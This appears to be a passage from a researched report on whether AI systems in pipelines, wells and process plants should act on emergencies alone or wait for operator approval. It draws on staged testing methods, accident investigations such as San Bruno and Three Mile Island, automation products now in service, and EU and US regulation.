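**A training simulator with real crews** can show how many wrong recommendations operators catch, how long they take to approve one, and what happens in an alarm flood. The simulation must keep running while operators decide, and some recommendations must be wrong. If the true catch rate is around 60 per cent, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 90 wrong recommendations. A company would have to spread these over many crews and sessions, because a crew that sees one error after another will become unusually suspicious.

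A simulator is also the best place to compare recommend-and-confirm, act-unless-vetoed and autonomous response on the same faults. Bye suggests that a system could randomly mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert, which he calls a wild idea. This could be tried safely in a simulator.

**Hardware-in-the-loop testing** connects the real controllers, network and AI computer to a simulated plant that runs in real time. It can reveal slow replies, lost messages and commands in the wrong units. Engineers can cut the AI's connection halfway through a sequence to see whether the ordinary controllers take over safely. They can also check that the trip works when the AI computer freezes or sends a stream of bad commands. In the gas-vessel example, the autonomous response had 50 seconds to spare, so a one-minute network delay would cause a trip. The plant is still simulated, so errors in the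 model's physics remain hidden.

In **silent running**, the AI reads live measurements from the real plant and records what it would do, but sends no commands. This can reveal forecast errors that no simulator test would show. Whenever nobody intervenes, engineers can compare the AI's forecast for doing nothing with what the plant did.

Alhazmi's models acted in two-thirds of the 48-hour runs that needed no action. A week or two of observation would almost certainly reveal an AI that intervened this often. Showing that an AI acts unnecessarily in fewer than 1 per cent of such periods would take about 300 periods without an error, which ten similar units could complete in 60 days.

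Emergencies are too rare for a company to learn much about them from silent running. If ordinary control fails once every 11 years on each unit, a company with 100 units would see about nine failures a year. It would learn whether the AI recognised them, but not whether the AI's response would have worked.

**Bounded authority** lets the AI act on the plant within fixed limits. At first it might start a standby pump or cut production by up to 10 per cent, both of which an operator can reverse. It could not stop the compressor, open a vent or act on the trip. Operators could initially confirm every action. The company could then drop confirmation for actions where the earlier stages had shown that delay did more harm than the AI's mistakes.

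Only this stage can show how the AI's actions affect the real plant over weeks, and whether operators stop checking the AI or lose practice. Before the stage begins, the company should decide what would end it, such as a trip caused by the AI or a forecast that differed from the plant's actual behavior by more than a set amount. A new model version should go back through replay and the simulator before it is given the same authority as the old version.

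## What accident investigations show about slow people and wrong automation

Emergencies at any one plant are too rare for its owner to learn much from them, but official investigators have reconstructed some of the worst emergencies minute by minute. Their reports describe problems that the simulated trials left out, such as missing valves, incomplete maps and disagreements between colleagues. None of these accidents involved AI, and the investigators did not consider what AI would have done, so every statement below about how AI might have changed the outcome is an inference.

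### San Bruno: 95 minutes to stop the gas

On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline burst in a residential area of San Bruno, California. Eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes. The pipe had contained a badly welded section since 1956. The times below come from *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the pipeline's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E).

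| Time (pm) | Minutes after the rupture | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6:11 | 0 | The pipeline ruptures |
| 6:15 | 4 | The control room has low-pressure alarms from Martin Station, north of the break, and reports of a fire |
| 6:18 | 7 | PG&E's dispatch centre learns of an explosion |
| 6:35 | 24 | Two mechanics report to a PG&E yard without waiting for orders |
| 7:06 | 55 | The mechanics leave to close the valves |
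| 7:29 | 78 | The control room closes the valves at Martin Station remotely |
| 7:30 | 79 | The mechanics close the valve south of the break by hand |
| 7:46 | 95 | The mechanics close the valve north of the break by hand |

The NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Report* calls this response time excessively long. More than half of that time passed before anyone set out for the valves. PG&E had no clear command structure for such an emergency, so several operators phoned the same supervisor, and control room staff spent much of their time briefing other employees. At 6:53 one operator was certain that the large transmission pipeline had broken, but two minutes later another still thought it was a smaller distribution pipe.

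An AI system could probably have answered that question much sooner. The pressure at Martin Station fell from about 27 bar to 14 bar in three minutes, which suggests a major break. Finding the break would have been harder, because PG&E had only a few, irregularly spaced pressure sensors on the line and no software to compare their readings with a model of the pipeline.

An autonomous system could also have closed the valves at Martin Station more than an hour earlier. But gas was reaching the break from both directions, and the two nearest valves had no remote control, so gas would have kept coming from the south until a mechanic arrived. A PG&E manager acknowledged that remote-control valves could have saved about an hour.

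With such valves, even a five-minute wait for approval would have been short compared with the 95 minutes PG&E took. A bigger risk is that the operator would have refused. When a supervisor asked at 7:25 about closing the Martin Station valves remotely, an operator preferred to have mechanics close the line valves by hand, so that fewer customers would lose gas. The operator closed the remote valves only after a supervisor at the scene asked for it. The operator could easily have raised the same objection to a recommendation at 6:15, when there was less evidence of a break.

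Fixed logic would probably have been enough. The NTSB calculated that the fall in pressure would have closed an automatic valve north of the break, and probably one to the south. PG&E had decided against such valves in 2006, arguing that most of the damage from a rupture happens in the first 30 seconds. The NTSB disagreed because the fire spread further and kept firefighters out longer as the gas continued to burn. A federal rule on valves for new pipelines followed years later.

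Companies also worried that automatic valves would close in response to harmless pressure changes. The NTSB describes newer valves that track what is normal for the line, alert the control room when the conditions for closing are met, and let an operator override the closure. This is close to a system that acts unless a person vetoes it, and it would have suited San Bruno because a busy or undecided control room would not have delayed the closure.

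### Merrimack Valley: alarms without valves

Eight years later, control room operators received prompt warning of a gas emergency but could do almost nothing about it. NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) describes a network in and around Lawrence, Massachusetts, where fourteen regulator stations reduced the gas pressure from about 5 bar to about 0.03 bar before it reached homes. The homes had no regulators, so a fault at one station could affect every customer. On 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas entered the network. Fires and explosions killed one person and damaged 131 buildings.

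The control room in Ohio received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04 pm, and the controller phoned a technician two minutes later. But the system could only monitor pressures, so technicians had to drive to the stations to check them. The first fire department received word at 4:11. At 4:30 a technician at the Winthrop Avenue station heard a large flow of gas and shut off the station's regulators. Crews did not finish closing the valves for the whole network until 7:24.

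The controller was not slow. An AI with the same equipment could not have closed a valve either, whether or not it needed approval. It could have warned earlier, because the monitoring system recorded a sudden rise in pressure at 3:57, seven minutes before the alarm. If the technicians had started seven minutes sooner and taken just as long, they would have isolated the station at 4:23, still 12 minutes after the first fire department's notification.

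Either design would have needed a remotely operated valve at every station, and pressure or flow readings that showed which station was at fault, to do much better. Technicians had to check all 14 stations because the first two alarms came from other locations. With those additions, an operator could have taken 30 seconds to approve closing one station and still stopped the gas far sooner than a technician could drive there.

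Without them, a system could have stopped the gas only by shutting down the whole network, which served more than 8,000 customers. This resembles the gas cut-off in the earlier break-even example, where a mistake was serious enough to justify waiting for human confirmation unless the delay would cause many correct responses to fail.

### Regulators that measured the wrong pipe

The Merrimack Valley accident shows the danger of automation that acts on bad data. Each station had two regulators in series, one to control the pressure and one as a backup. Both measured the pressure downstream through small pipes called sensing lines. At Winthrop Avenue, the sensing lines ran to an old cast-iron main that a crew was replacing.

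Shortly before 4 pm, the crew isolated the old main, as its instructions required. The pressure inside the main fell, and both regulators opened fully to restore it. The extra gas went into the live network, whose pressure neither regulator was measuring any more. The NTSB had the regulators tested afterwards, and they worked as designed. The backup gave no protection because it measured pressure in the same pipe as the main regulator. An almost identical accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977.

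The San Bruno accident also began with lost measurements. According to CPUC, California's utilities regulator, a short circuit during electrical work cut power to pressure instruments at a terminal about 39 miles away. CPUC says the valves that regulated the pipeline's pressure then opened fully, as they were designed to do when they lost their signal. A protective valve that needed no electronic input limited the pressure to about 27 bar, but the rise still burst the flawed pipe 50 minutes later.

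A learned controller that read only the sensing lines at Winthrop Avenue would probably have made the same mistake as the regulators, because falling pressure normally means the network needs more gas. It would have needed a second reading from the live network and a rule to stop opening the valve when the two readings moved in opposite directions. An operator asked to approve the opening would also have needed both readings, because adding gas would have looked sensible from the sensing-line pressure alone.

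The AI would also have needed better records. The engineer who planned the work relied largely on the company's electronic map, which left out the sensing lines that paper records showed. In 2016 a construction leader had mentioned in an email that the lines would have to move, but after a long delay most of the project's staff had changed, and nobody had put the task in the work plan. A simulator built from the electronic map would also have lacked the lines, so a checking program that used it might have approved the plan.

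The NTSB recommended protection that no single mistake or equipment failure could defeat. It also listed temporary measures that would have helped during the work, including relief valves, valves that slam shut automatically, and staff posted at critical points to close valves by hand. None of these needs AI, and a relief valve does not depend on a person or program working out what has gone wrong.

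### Milford Haven: too many alarms to see the problem

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises an accident in Wales on 24 July 1994. The control screens gave no proper overview of the process, and there were so many alarms that the operators responded less effectively. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The company had also modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

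An AI system would have needed the overview that the operators lacked and a model that included the modification. It would also have needed to prioritize safe shutdown over continued production. A controller trained mainly to keep production going might have made the same choice as the staff.

Recommend-and-confirm looks weaker here than in the two gas accidents. A request for approval would have been one more message in an alarm flood, and several participants in the formaldehyde experiment overlooked the AI's suggestions at first. A shutdown that went ahead unless vetoed would not have depended on operators noticing a message, but operators determined to keep the unit running might have vetoed it.

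### Three Mile Island: people overruled a correct response

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators reversed a correct automatic response. At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

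Two minutes into the accident at Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically and began injecting about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Water later stopped covering much of the core, which was severely damaged. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the flow alone, even with a relief valve stuck open.

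The operators acted quickly, but misleading evidence and poor training led them to the wrong conclusion. They took a light to mean that the relief valve had closed, when it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The water level also rose in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. The operators had learned to treat this as a sign of too much water, but steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank.

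Other readings pointed to a leak. The reactor's pressure was falling, and the pipe below the relief valve reached 285 °F. An emergency procedure listed 200 °F as a sign that the valve was open, but the operators were used to readings close to that because of a small leak that predated the accident. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. It took 2 hours and 22 minutes for someone to close the backup valve, which stopped the leak.

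Fixed logic had already started the pumps, so the task left for an AI system was to recognise the leak from the falling pressure and the hot pipe, and to discount the valve light. A system that relied on the light and the water level would probably have recommended cutting the flow, and the operators would have approved, since they had reached the same conclusion. With full autonomy, the system could have cut the flow without asking.

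If the AI had diagnosed the leak correctly, it would have helped most by challenging the operators when they reduced the flow. This reverses recommend-and-confirm, because the person proposes an action and the software checks it. A simpler safeguard would have been fixed logic that kept the pumps running while the reactor's pressure was low, in line with the British nuclear guidance that operators should not be able to cancel a safety system that is working correctly. But any such logic needs an exception for pumps that start when nothing is wrong, and a person or a system has to judge when that exception applies.

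### What 30 chemical accidents add

Individual accidents can support either side of the argument, so a larger sample may be more useful. Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025), in *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, coded 30 reports that the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) released between September 2017 and May 2025. None of the accidents involved AI. A tool built on ChatGPT extracted information from each report, and the researchers checked its output against the text. The table converts their published percentages into numbers of cases.

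| Type of failure | Cases (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Human error in a procedure or operation | 8 |
| Delayed or missed maintenance or inspection | 7 |
| Over-reliance on automation | 6 |
| Passive monitoring, from fatigue or disengagement | 5 |
| Mode confusion, or misunderstanding what the automation is doing | 4 |

Wen and colleagues count every type of failure except maintenance as human-related, which gives 23 cases, or about 77 per cent. The list has no category for failed sensors, faulty control systems or poor design, so every accident had to count as either a human-related or a maintenance failure. The figure therefore does not mean that autonomous systems could have prevented 77 per cent of the accidents.

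In one of their own examples, an operator added the wrong chemical to a tank, and the mixture released hydrogen, which exploded and killed four people. The plant had no working hydrogen detector. The extraction tool recorded this as a failure of perception and response, but neither category appears in the final list. An AI system at this plant could not have responded to the gas without a working detector.

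Other investigators classify accidents differently. In its Merrimack Valley report, the NTSB reviewed seven earlier accidents in which high-pressure gas entered low-pressure networks. It attributed three to operator error, three to outside damage, such as a bulldozer hitting a station, and one to misplaced sensing lines. Seven accidents are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show how much the share attributed to people depends on the categories investigators use.

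Of the 23 human-related cases, 15 involve people relying on automation, watching it or misunderstanding it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that giving the automation more authority could make these problems worse. Wen and colleagues also coded 30 accidents involving automated vehicles, where people mostly supervised. Passive monitoring was the most common failure in those accidents, with 11 cases, compared with five in the chemical accidents.

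Human intervention fully worked in two of the 30 chemical accidents, partly worked in three and failed in 25. The researchers classed the human role as an emergency override in only two cases and as maintenance in nine, so many of these accidents may have had little in common with an operator deciding whether to approve an AI's emergency action. The failures may therefore be weaker evidence against relying on operators than they first appear.

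### The emergencies that ended quietly

The 25 failures have a more basic limitation, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge briefly: they come from accident reports. When an operator notices an alarm, closes the right valve and returns the plant to normal, there is usually no accident for the CSB to investigate. The rate at which operators fail is

failures / (failures + emergencies that operators ended safely)

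and accident reports supply very few cases for the second part of the denominator.

Suppose two industries each have 1,000 emergencies. Operators end 980 of them safely in the first industry and 700 in the second, so the first has 20 accidents and the second has 300. If investigators study 20 accidents from each industry, they will find in both samples that operators prevented none of the accidents, although operators in the second industry fail 15 times as often.

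Successful automation is just as hard to see in these records, because a trip that stops a compressor in time rarely leads to a public investigation. Accident reports therefore cannot show whether people or automatic systems fail more often.

The records also leave out much of the harm that wrong automatic actions cause. An unnecessary shutdown may lose a company a great deal of production without injuring anyone. An operator who refuses a bad recommendation may prevent an accident that nobody hears about. For the earlier break-even calculation, accident reports therefore provide more evidence on the harm from missing a needed action than on how often an operator's refusal prevents a wrong one. Using them alone would tend to make confirmation look less valuable than it is.

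The Merrimack Valley report includes a rare record of less serious events: four overpressure events and one near miss in the parent company's networks over the previous 15 years, none of which NTSB had investigated. In January 2018, eight months before the disaster, the company followed up a service complaint in Longmeadow, Massachusetts, and found gas at about four times its normal pressure. Debris had collected in both the main and the backup regulator at one station, so the two had failed together there as well. Workers removed the debris, and the pressure returned to normal.

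The near miss was in Kentucky in 2014, when a crew digging for a leak almost hit a sensing line. In response, the company required that specialists be consulted about any digging within 25 feet of a station with sensing lines. The work that caused the 2018 disaster was more than 2,000 feet from the station, so the rule did not apply.

An accident can also end without serious harm even though the operators made mistakes. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps, as operators at Three Mile Island later did. There was no serious harm, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the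 core. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

A fair comparison of operators and automation would therefore count every emergency, including those that ended well, and judge whether each response was correct. The Commission had part of this count for nuclear power. US plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years, and a 1974 study had estimated how often small coolant leaks would occur. The Commission concluded from these figures that the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within that time. Chemical plants and gas networks could make a similar count from their alarm logs and trip records, but someone would have to review the responses that caused no harm as carefully as those that did.

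## Systems already in service on pipelines, wells and plants

Official reports leave out most of the emergencies that automatic equipment ended safely, so this section looks at what companies already use. Some of this equipment follows fixed rules to act in an emergency without human confirmation. The AI in service mostly runs plants in normal conditions or advises operators, although one product launched in 2026 may do more.

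### Pipeline valves that close by themselves

Three kinds of valve can stop the flow into a broken pipeline. Someone has to travel to a manual valve and turn it. A controller can close a remote-control valve from the control room. An automatic shut-off valve closes by itself when its instruments detect a change that suggests a break, such as a rapid fall in pressure. Neither the remote-control valve nor the automatic valve needs AI.

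The US requirement comes from *Pipeline Safety* (2022), a rule by the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). It applies to most new onshore gas transmission and hazardous liquid pipelines at least 6 inches in diameter, and to older ones where a company replaces at least 2 miles of pipe in a 5-mile stretch within two years. The company must install automatic or remote-control valves on these lines and close them as soon as practicable, and no more than 30 minutes, after identifying a rupture. It may use manual valves only if it can show that the other two kinds are not feasible and that manual valves would be just as safe.

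The company can therefore choose between automatic and remote-control valves. A controller who took 30 seconds to approve a closure would use less than 2 per cent of the time limit.

The time taken to identify a rupture, before those 30 minutes begin, could matter much more. PHMSA originally proposed to give companies 10 minutes to identify a rupture and another 40 to close the valves. Its advisory committees, which have equal numbers of government, industry and public members, supported a 30-minute limit for closure if PHMSA dropped the 10-minute limit for identification. PHMSA made both changes. The rule now requires companies to have written procedures for identifying a rupture but sets no fixed time for doing so.

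Two accidents in 2010 show how much difference this can make. At San Bruno, according to the account in the rule, PG&E confirmed the rupture at 7:25 pm and isolated the pipe at 7:46. The response took 21 minutes from confirmation, which is within the new limit, but by then the gas had burned for 95 minutes. Near Marshall, Michigan, Enbridge's control room received signs of a break in an oil pipeline within minutes, but the company took 18 hours to confirm it. Enbridge closed its remote-control valves immediately after confirming the break. About 800,000 gallons (3 million litres) of oil escaped.

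An AI system that recognised ruptures from pressure and flow readings could shorten the recognition stage of the response, which has no time limit, even if a controller still gave the order to close the valves.

An automatic valve closes without anyone having to identify the rupture, but engineers have to choose the pressure that triggers it. If they set that pressure too low, the valve may not close in time. The rule therefore requires them to model how the pressure would fall after a rupture, across the range of flows and weather they expect during the year, and to repeat the modeling when conditions change.

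### The case against automatic closure

If engineers set an automatic valve's closing pressure too high, harmless pressure changes will close it. PHMSA's *Summary of Comments ORNL ASV RCV Draft Report* includes a comment that many gas companies have had automatic valves close "without a plausible event", but the comment gives no figures. The trade publication EHS Daily Advisor reports that companies raised similar concerns with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. A false closure in winter can leave people without heat, but adjusting a valve to prevent false closures can stop it from closing in a real emergency.

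When PHMSA was writing its rule, a group of trade associations argued that it could take hours to reach a remote valve that had closed by mistake and restore the supply. They also said that closing a valve too early can disrupt customers as much as a rupture does. Northern Natural Gas, a pipeline company, asked for 60 minutes in total so that controllers could work out what a pressure change meant before cutting off homes and power stations.

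Ruptures are so rare that even a reliable automatic valve may close by mistake more often than it closes for a rupture. If a valve closed by mistake once in 50 years and its section of pipe ruptured once in 5,000, there would be 100 false closures for every rupture. Automatic closure would then be better than leaving the decision to a controller only if acting sooner in one rupture prevented more harm than 100 false closures caused. That might not be true for the only pipeline supplying a town in winter. With a remote-control valve, the controller can first compare readings from neighbouring stations, which should prevent most false closures but delays closure in a rupture.

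PHMSA gave people less freedom to decide whether to leave a valve open during a rupture. Commenters pointed out that a pipeline might be the only supply for a hospital or power plant. PHMSA replied that the rupture itself may cut off these customers, and that the gas remaining downstream can give a company time to redirect supplies. A company may plan to leave a valve open, but it has to apply to PHMSA in advance and agree the plan with local emergency services. PHMSA did not want companies and firefighters to be discussing the question while gas was escaping.

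The rule does not apply to most existing pipelines. It covers only new and entirely replaced pipe, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024). A pipeline as old as the one at San Bruno would be exempt until its owner replaced enough of it. The National Academies' *Assessing the Need for New Regulatory Standards*, which summarizes the same study, advises against a broad requirement for existing pipelines at present.

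PHMSA has since changed some details, but the 30-minute limit remains. PHMSA (2023) and PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2024) corrected the text, partly because of a federal appeals court decision. In April 2026, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) proposed giving companies 90 days instead of 14 to get the valves working after a pipeline enters service, so a new pipeline could carry gas for three months before anyone could close its valves remotely. PHMSA expects most companies to finish sooner, and estimates that the change would save only $20,877 a year in total. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

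A separate PHMSA proposal on valve maintenance, *Pipeline Safety* (2026), would let companies wait up to 15 months between valve inspections on hazardous liquid pipelines. Under the proof-testing formula given earlier, a longer interval makes it more likely that a valve has stuck unnoticed.

### Wells that shut themselves in

While a crew drills a well, the weight of the drilling fluid normally keeps oil, gas and water in the surrounding rock. If the drilling fluid is too light, the oil, gas or water can flow into the well, which drillers call an influx or a kick. An uncontrolled influx can become a blowout. To prevent one, the driller has to notice the influx and move the drill pipe so that no thick joint sits where the seals will close. The driller then stops the rotation and the pumps, and closes the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well.

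The Aberdeen company Safe Influx has developed a system that does all of this automatically. The driller can intervene at any point, according to OGV Energy's *Automated Well Control*, but the system does not wait for approval. The companies running the well agree the trigger in advance. Safe Influx's *Automated Well Control Value Proposition* (2024) gives 5 barrels of influx (about 800 litres) or a 10 per cent rise in flow as a typical trigger, and also lists 10 to 15 barrels as common.

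This response is autonomous but works more like a trip than like AI. Atchison and Dunphy write in *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate automated well control* that engineers consider the possible scenarios in advance and decide what to monitor and which steps to take. Atchison works for Safe Influx and Dunphy for a company that makes rig controls.

Safe Influx compared the system with human drillers on a simulator. Bond reports in the trade magazine Engineer Live that the system shut in wells up to five times faster than the drillers, and that the influx was typically 20 to 25 per cent of the volume in a manual shut-in. Other published figures range from 10 to 20 per cent. Safe Influx says in OGV Energy's *Simulator tests show life saving potential of new oilfield product* that the only alternative was testing on real wells, which would have cost much more.

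Faster action may not explain the whole difference. The total influx is roughly

influx = volume when the response starts + flow rate × time to shut in

Suppose fluid enters at 4 barrels a minute, and the system and the driller both start responding once 5 barrels have entered. If the system takes one minute to shut in the well and the driller takes five, 9 barrels enter with the system and 25 with the driller. The automatic shut-in lets in 36 per cent as much fluid as the manual one, although it is five times faster. For that figure to be 25 per cent, the fluid would have to enter at 15 barrels a minute, or the driller would have to start responding at 16 barrels instead of 5. Some of the benefit in the tests may therefore have come from detecting the influx sooner, which a system that only warned the driller could also do.

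A design between full autonomy and waiting for confirmation would automate only part of the response. JPT's *Automation Reduces Human Error in Influx Detection and Well Control* describes a system that helps the driller detect an influx, position the pipe and prepare to shut in the well. Its monitoring is also meant to reduce false alarms. If the driller still closes the blowout preventer, the system speeds up the preparation but leaves the most important step to a person.

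Safe Influx has also tested its system on real rig equipment in front of more than 30 people from the industry. The Net Zero Technology Centre and Offshore Engineer's *Automated Well Control System Tested* both report that the company was then looking for partners to run longer trials on working rigs in the North Sea.

The comparison with drillers comes from simulators, and results on a working rig could favor automation more or less. A driller who is not expecting an influx may respond more slowly than one in a test, which would make automation more valuable. But real instruments may trigger more false shut-ins. Each one stops drilling, and the pipe can stick in the well while it is not moving.

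Safe Influx's argument also relies on an estimate that human error causes up to 67 per cent of blowouts. As with the chemical accidents, this share does not show how many blowouts an automatic system would have prevented.

### Learned controllers in normal operation

At least one large gas plant now uses controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese supplier of control systems, announced that several of its AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. This process washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam for reuse. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes the process as one of the most dynamic and energy-intensive parts of gas processing.

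Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, checked their reliability, and introduced them in three phases. In early results, the process used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power. It also ran more steadily, and operators intervened much less often. These are the company's own figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when it published them.

All of these results concern normal operation. Yokogawa does not report that the agents have handled an emergency or are meant to. It defines autonomous control AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but gives no example from Fadhili.

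Yokogawa also gives little detail about what happens near a limit. It connected the agents to its existing control system so that the safety functions would still protect the plant. Trips presumably work as before, but Yokogawa does not explain in the announcement whether the agents hand control to an operator before a trip. If they do, the operator may be out of practice, since the agents have taken over much of the manual work.

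RoviSys installs learned controllers. In Chemical Processing's *AI on the Plant Floor Is Not What You Think It Is* (2026), its director of industrial AI, Bryan DeBois, says the system's decisions appear on a display beside the operator's usual screen, and the operator can override them. Engineers can also program limits outside which the system returns control to the operator. DeBois gives the example of starting a new product on a production line.

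An operator can prepare for a new product, but in an emergency the same rule could return control to the operator just as the readings became unusual, when it might already be too late to take over.

DeBois also describes a glass-bottle factory where the system recommended adjusting a plunger that drops molten glass. The advice contradicted what a 20-year veteran believed about the process, but he tried it and the bottle met its specifications. This is a single story from a company that sells the technology, but it shows how an experienced operator could refuse a correct recommendation. Trying a strange suggestion on one bottle risks little, and an operator would have good reason to be more cautious with pressure rising in a reactor.

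DeBois advises keeping large language models away from the plant floor for now, because wrong information there could kill someone.

### What the 2026 control-room products may do

Emerson, which supplies control systems for power and water plants, limits its AI to advice. Its *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* explains that the AI in Ovation products suggests causes and corrective actions but does not control the process. Emerson's newer AI agents guide operators through tasks such as start-up, shutdown and alarm management.

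Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) calls fully autonomous operation a longer-term goal and argues that taking control away from operators adds unnecessary risk. It gives no data to support this. Its example of automatic fault detection concerns faults in the control system's own computers, including overloaded processors and low disk space. Detecting these faults is useful but very different from diagnosing a runaway reaction.

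ControlRooms, a smaller supplier, also leaves the response to people. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes four AI agents that detect problems, advise operators, record their observations and prepare summaries for the next shift. The company says it is live at more than 30 plants.

In June 2026, Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a control platform that makes recommendations and "automated decisions" (Honeywell, 2026). Its agents are meant to act on the operator's behalf to help resolve abnormal situations. The announcement does not list which actions they may take alone and which an operator must confirm.

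Trade reports add little reliable detail. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward autonomous control rooms* reports that the system can recommend corrective actions and in some cases carry them out. Industry EMEA's *Honeywell Launches Experion Cognition Platform* adds that advanced versions can change setpoints through the ordinary controllers before the plant trips. The setpoint claim is weak evidence of what the product does, because it comes from a background section that was not in Honeywell's announcement, on a page edited with AI assistance.

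The demonstration at Borouge's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi was a proof of concept, although the head of Honeywell's process automation business said that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that Borouge had completed the demonstration by January, after trials in 2025. In June, Borouge still planned more demonstrations and had not decided how widely to use the technology. Honeywell expected to start selling the product between July and September.

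Honeywell also reports that in several pilots the platform made predictions an average of five to ten minutes before alarms. If it could do this in an emergency, there would be less reason to let the agents act alone, because a 30-second approval would use only 5 to 10 per cent of the extra time. But the company does not report how many alarms the platform missed or how many of its predictions were wrong. Some emergencies, such as a turbine suddenly losing its load, may give no early signs.

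Honeywell and Chevron are also using AI to search past records for operator actions that returned a process to normal after particular alarms. Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes* describes the aim as helping operators respond. These records probably contain many routine problems but few serious emergencies, so the AI's advice may be weakest in those emergencies.

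The table compares the main systems.

| System | Who or what takes the action | Learned AI? | Role in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shut-off valve | The valve | No | Closes the pipeline |
| Remote-control valve | A controller | No | Closes the pipeline when the controller decides |
| Safe Influx | The system, though the driller can intervene | No, a preset trigger and sequence | Shuts in the well |
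| Yokogawa's agents at Fadhili | The agents | Yes | None reported |
| Emerson's Ovation AI | The operator | Yes | Advice |
| ControlRooms | The operator | Yes | Advice |
| Honeywell's Experion Cognition | The operator or the agents | Yes | Responds to abnormal situations, with its authority unclear |

None of these supplier statements or trade reports describes a plant that lets a learned controller or language model take emergency action without confirmation. They cover only a few companies, and a plant owner might not announce such a system, so one could still exist. Experion Cognition comes closest, but correcting a problem several minutes before an alarm is very different from shutting down a plant already in danger. Before using Experion Cognition, a company would need to know which actions its agents can take alone and whether an operator could reverse each one in time.

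## What laws and regulators allow

The main safety laws in the European Union, the United States, Britain and Norway do not generally require an operator to approve each emergency action by an AI system. They require companies to keep competent people in charge of hazardous plant and to show that their designs are safe. US nuclear rules come closest to requiring approval. Elsewhere, the preference for human approval comes mainly from official guidance and industry habit.

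| Regime | Main binding duty | Official guidance | Must a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People must be able to supervise, override and stop a high-risk system (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk | No |
| US chemical plants | Qualified operators must have responsibility for emergency shutdown | Limit AI control without a human in the loop | No |
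| US nuclear plants | Licensed operators must handle the reactor controls | Principles for AI, written with Britain and Canada | For some actions |
| Britain | Companies must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable | Assess the risks of AI; automate the early response to nuclear faults | No |
| Norway | Emergency shutdown must work independently of other systems, and people must be able to start it by hand | Guidelines that point to industry standards | No |

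Industry habit is similar in all of them: fixed trips act without permission, while AI mostly advises or runs the plant in normal conditions.

### Which plant systems are high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems. Automatic shutdowns that follow fixed rules, known as trips, are normally outside the Act because it covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

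An AI system can be high-risk because of where a company uses it. Annex III of the Act lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity because their failure could endanger people on a large scale (*Recital 55*). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft official guidelines, says that such a component must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. The government must also have designated the company using it as a "critical entity". The same system at a company without that status would fall outside Annex III.

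An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as pressure equipment, and that product needs an independent safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples of such components. One predicts runaway pressure, the other monitors gas concentrations, and both trigger a shutdown by themselves. The Commission treats them as systems to regulate, not to ban, which is good evidence that EU law permits autonomous response.

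Chemical plants are not on the Annex III list, so an AI supervisor at one would usually count as high-risk only because of the equipment it protects. The gas vessel in the earlier timing example would qualify, because its pressure and volume put it in the highest category of the Pressure Equipment Directive. But that directive excludes pipelines, well-control equipment and items designed specifically for nuclear use whose failure could release radioactivity, so an AI system that closed a blowout preventer would probably not be high-risk under it. Other safety law would still apply. The Seveso III Directive, for example, requires operators of major-hazard sites to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents.

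A system sold to save money can still fall under these rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a controller like the one at Fadhili, which saves steam and amine, might count in Europe if a wrong adjustment could release hydrogen sulphide.

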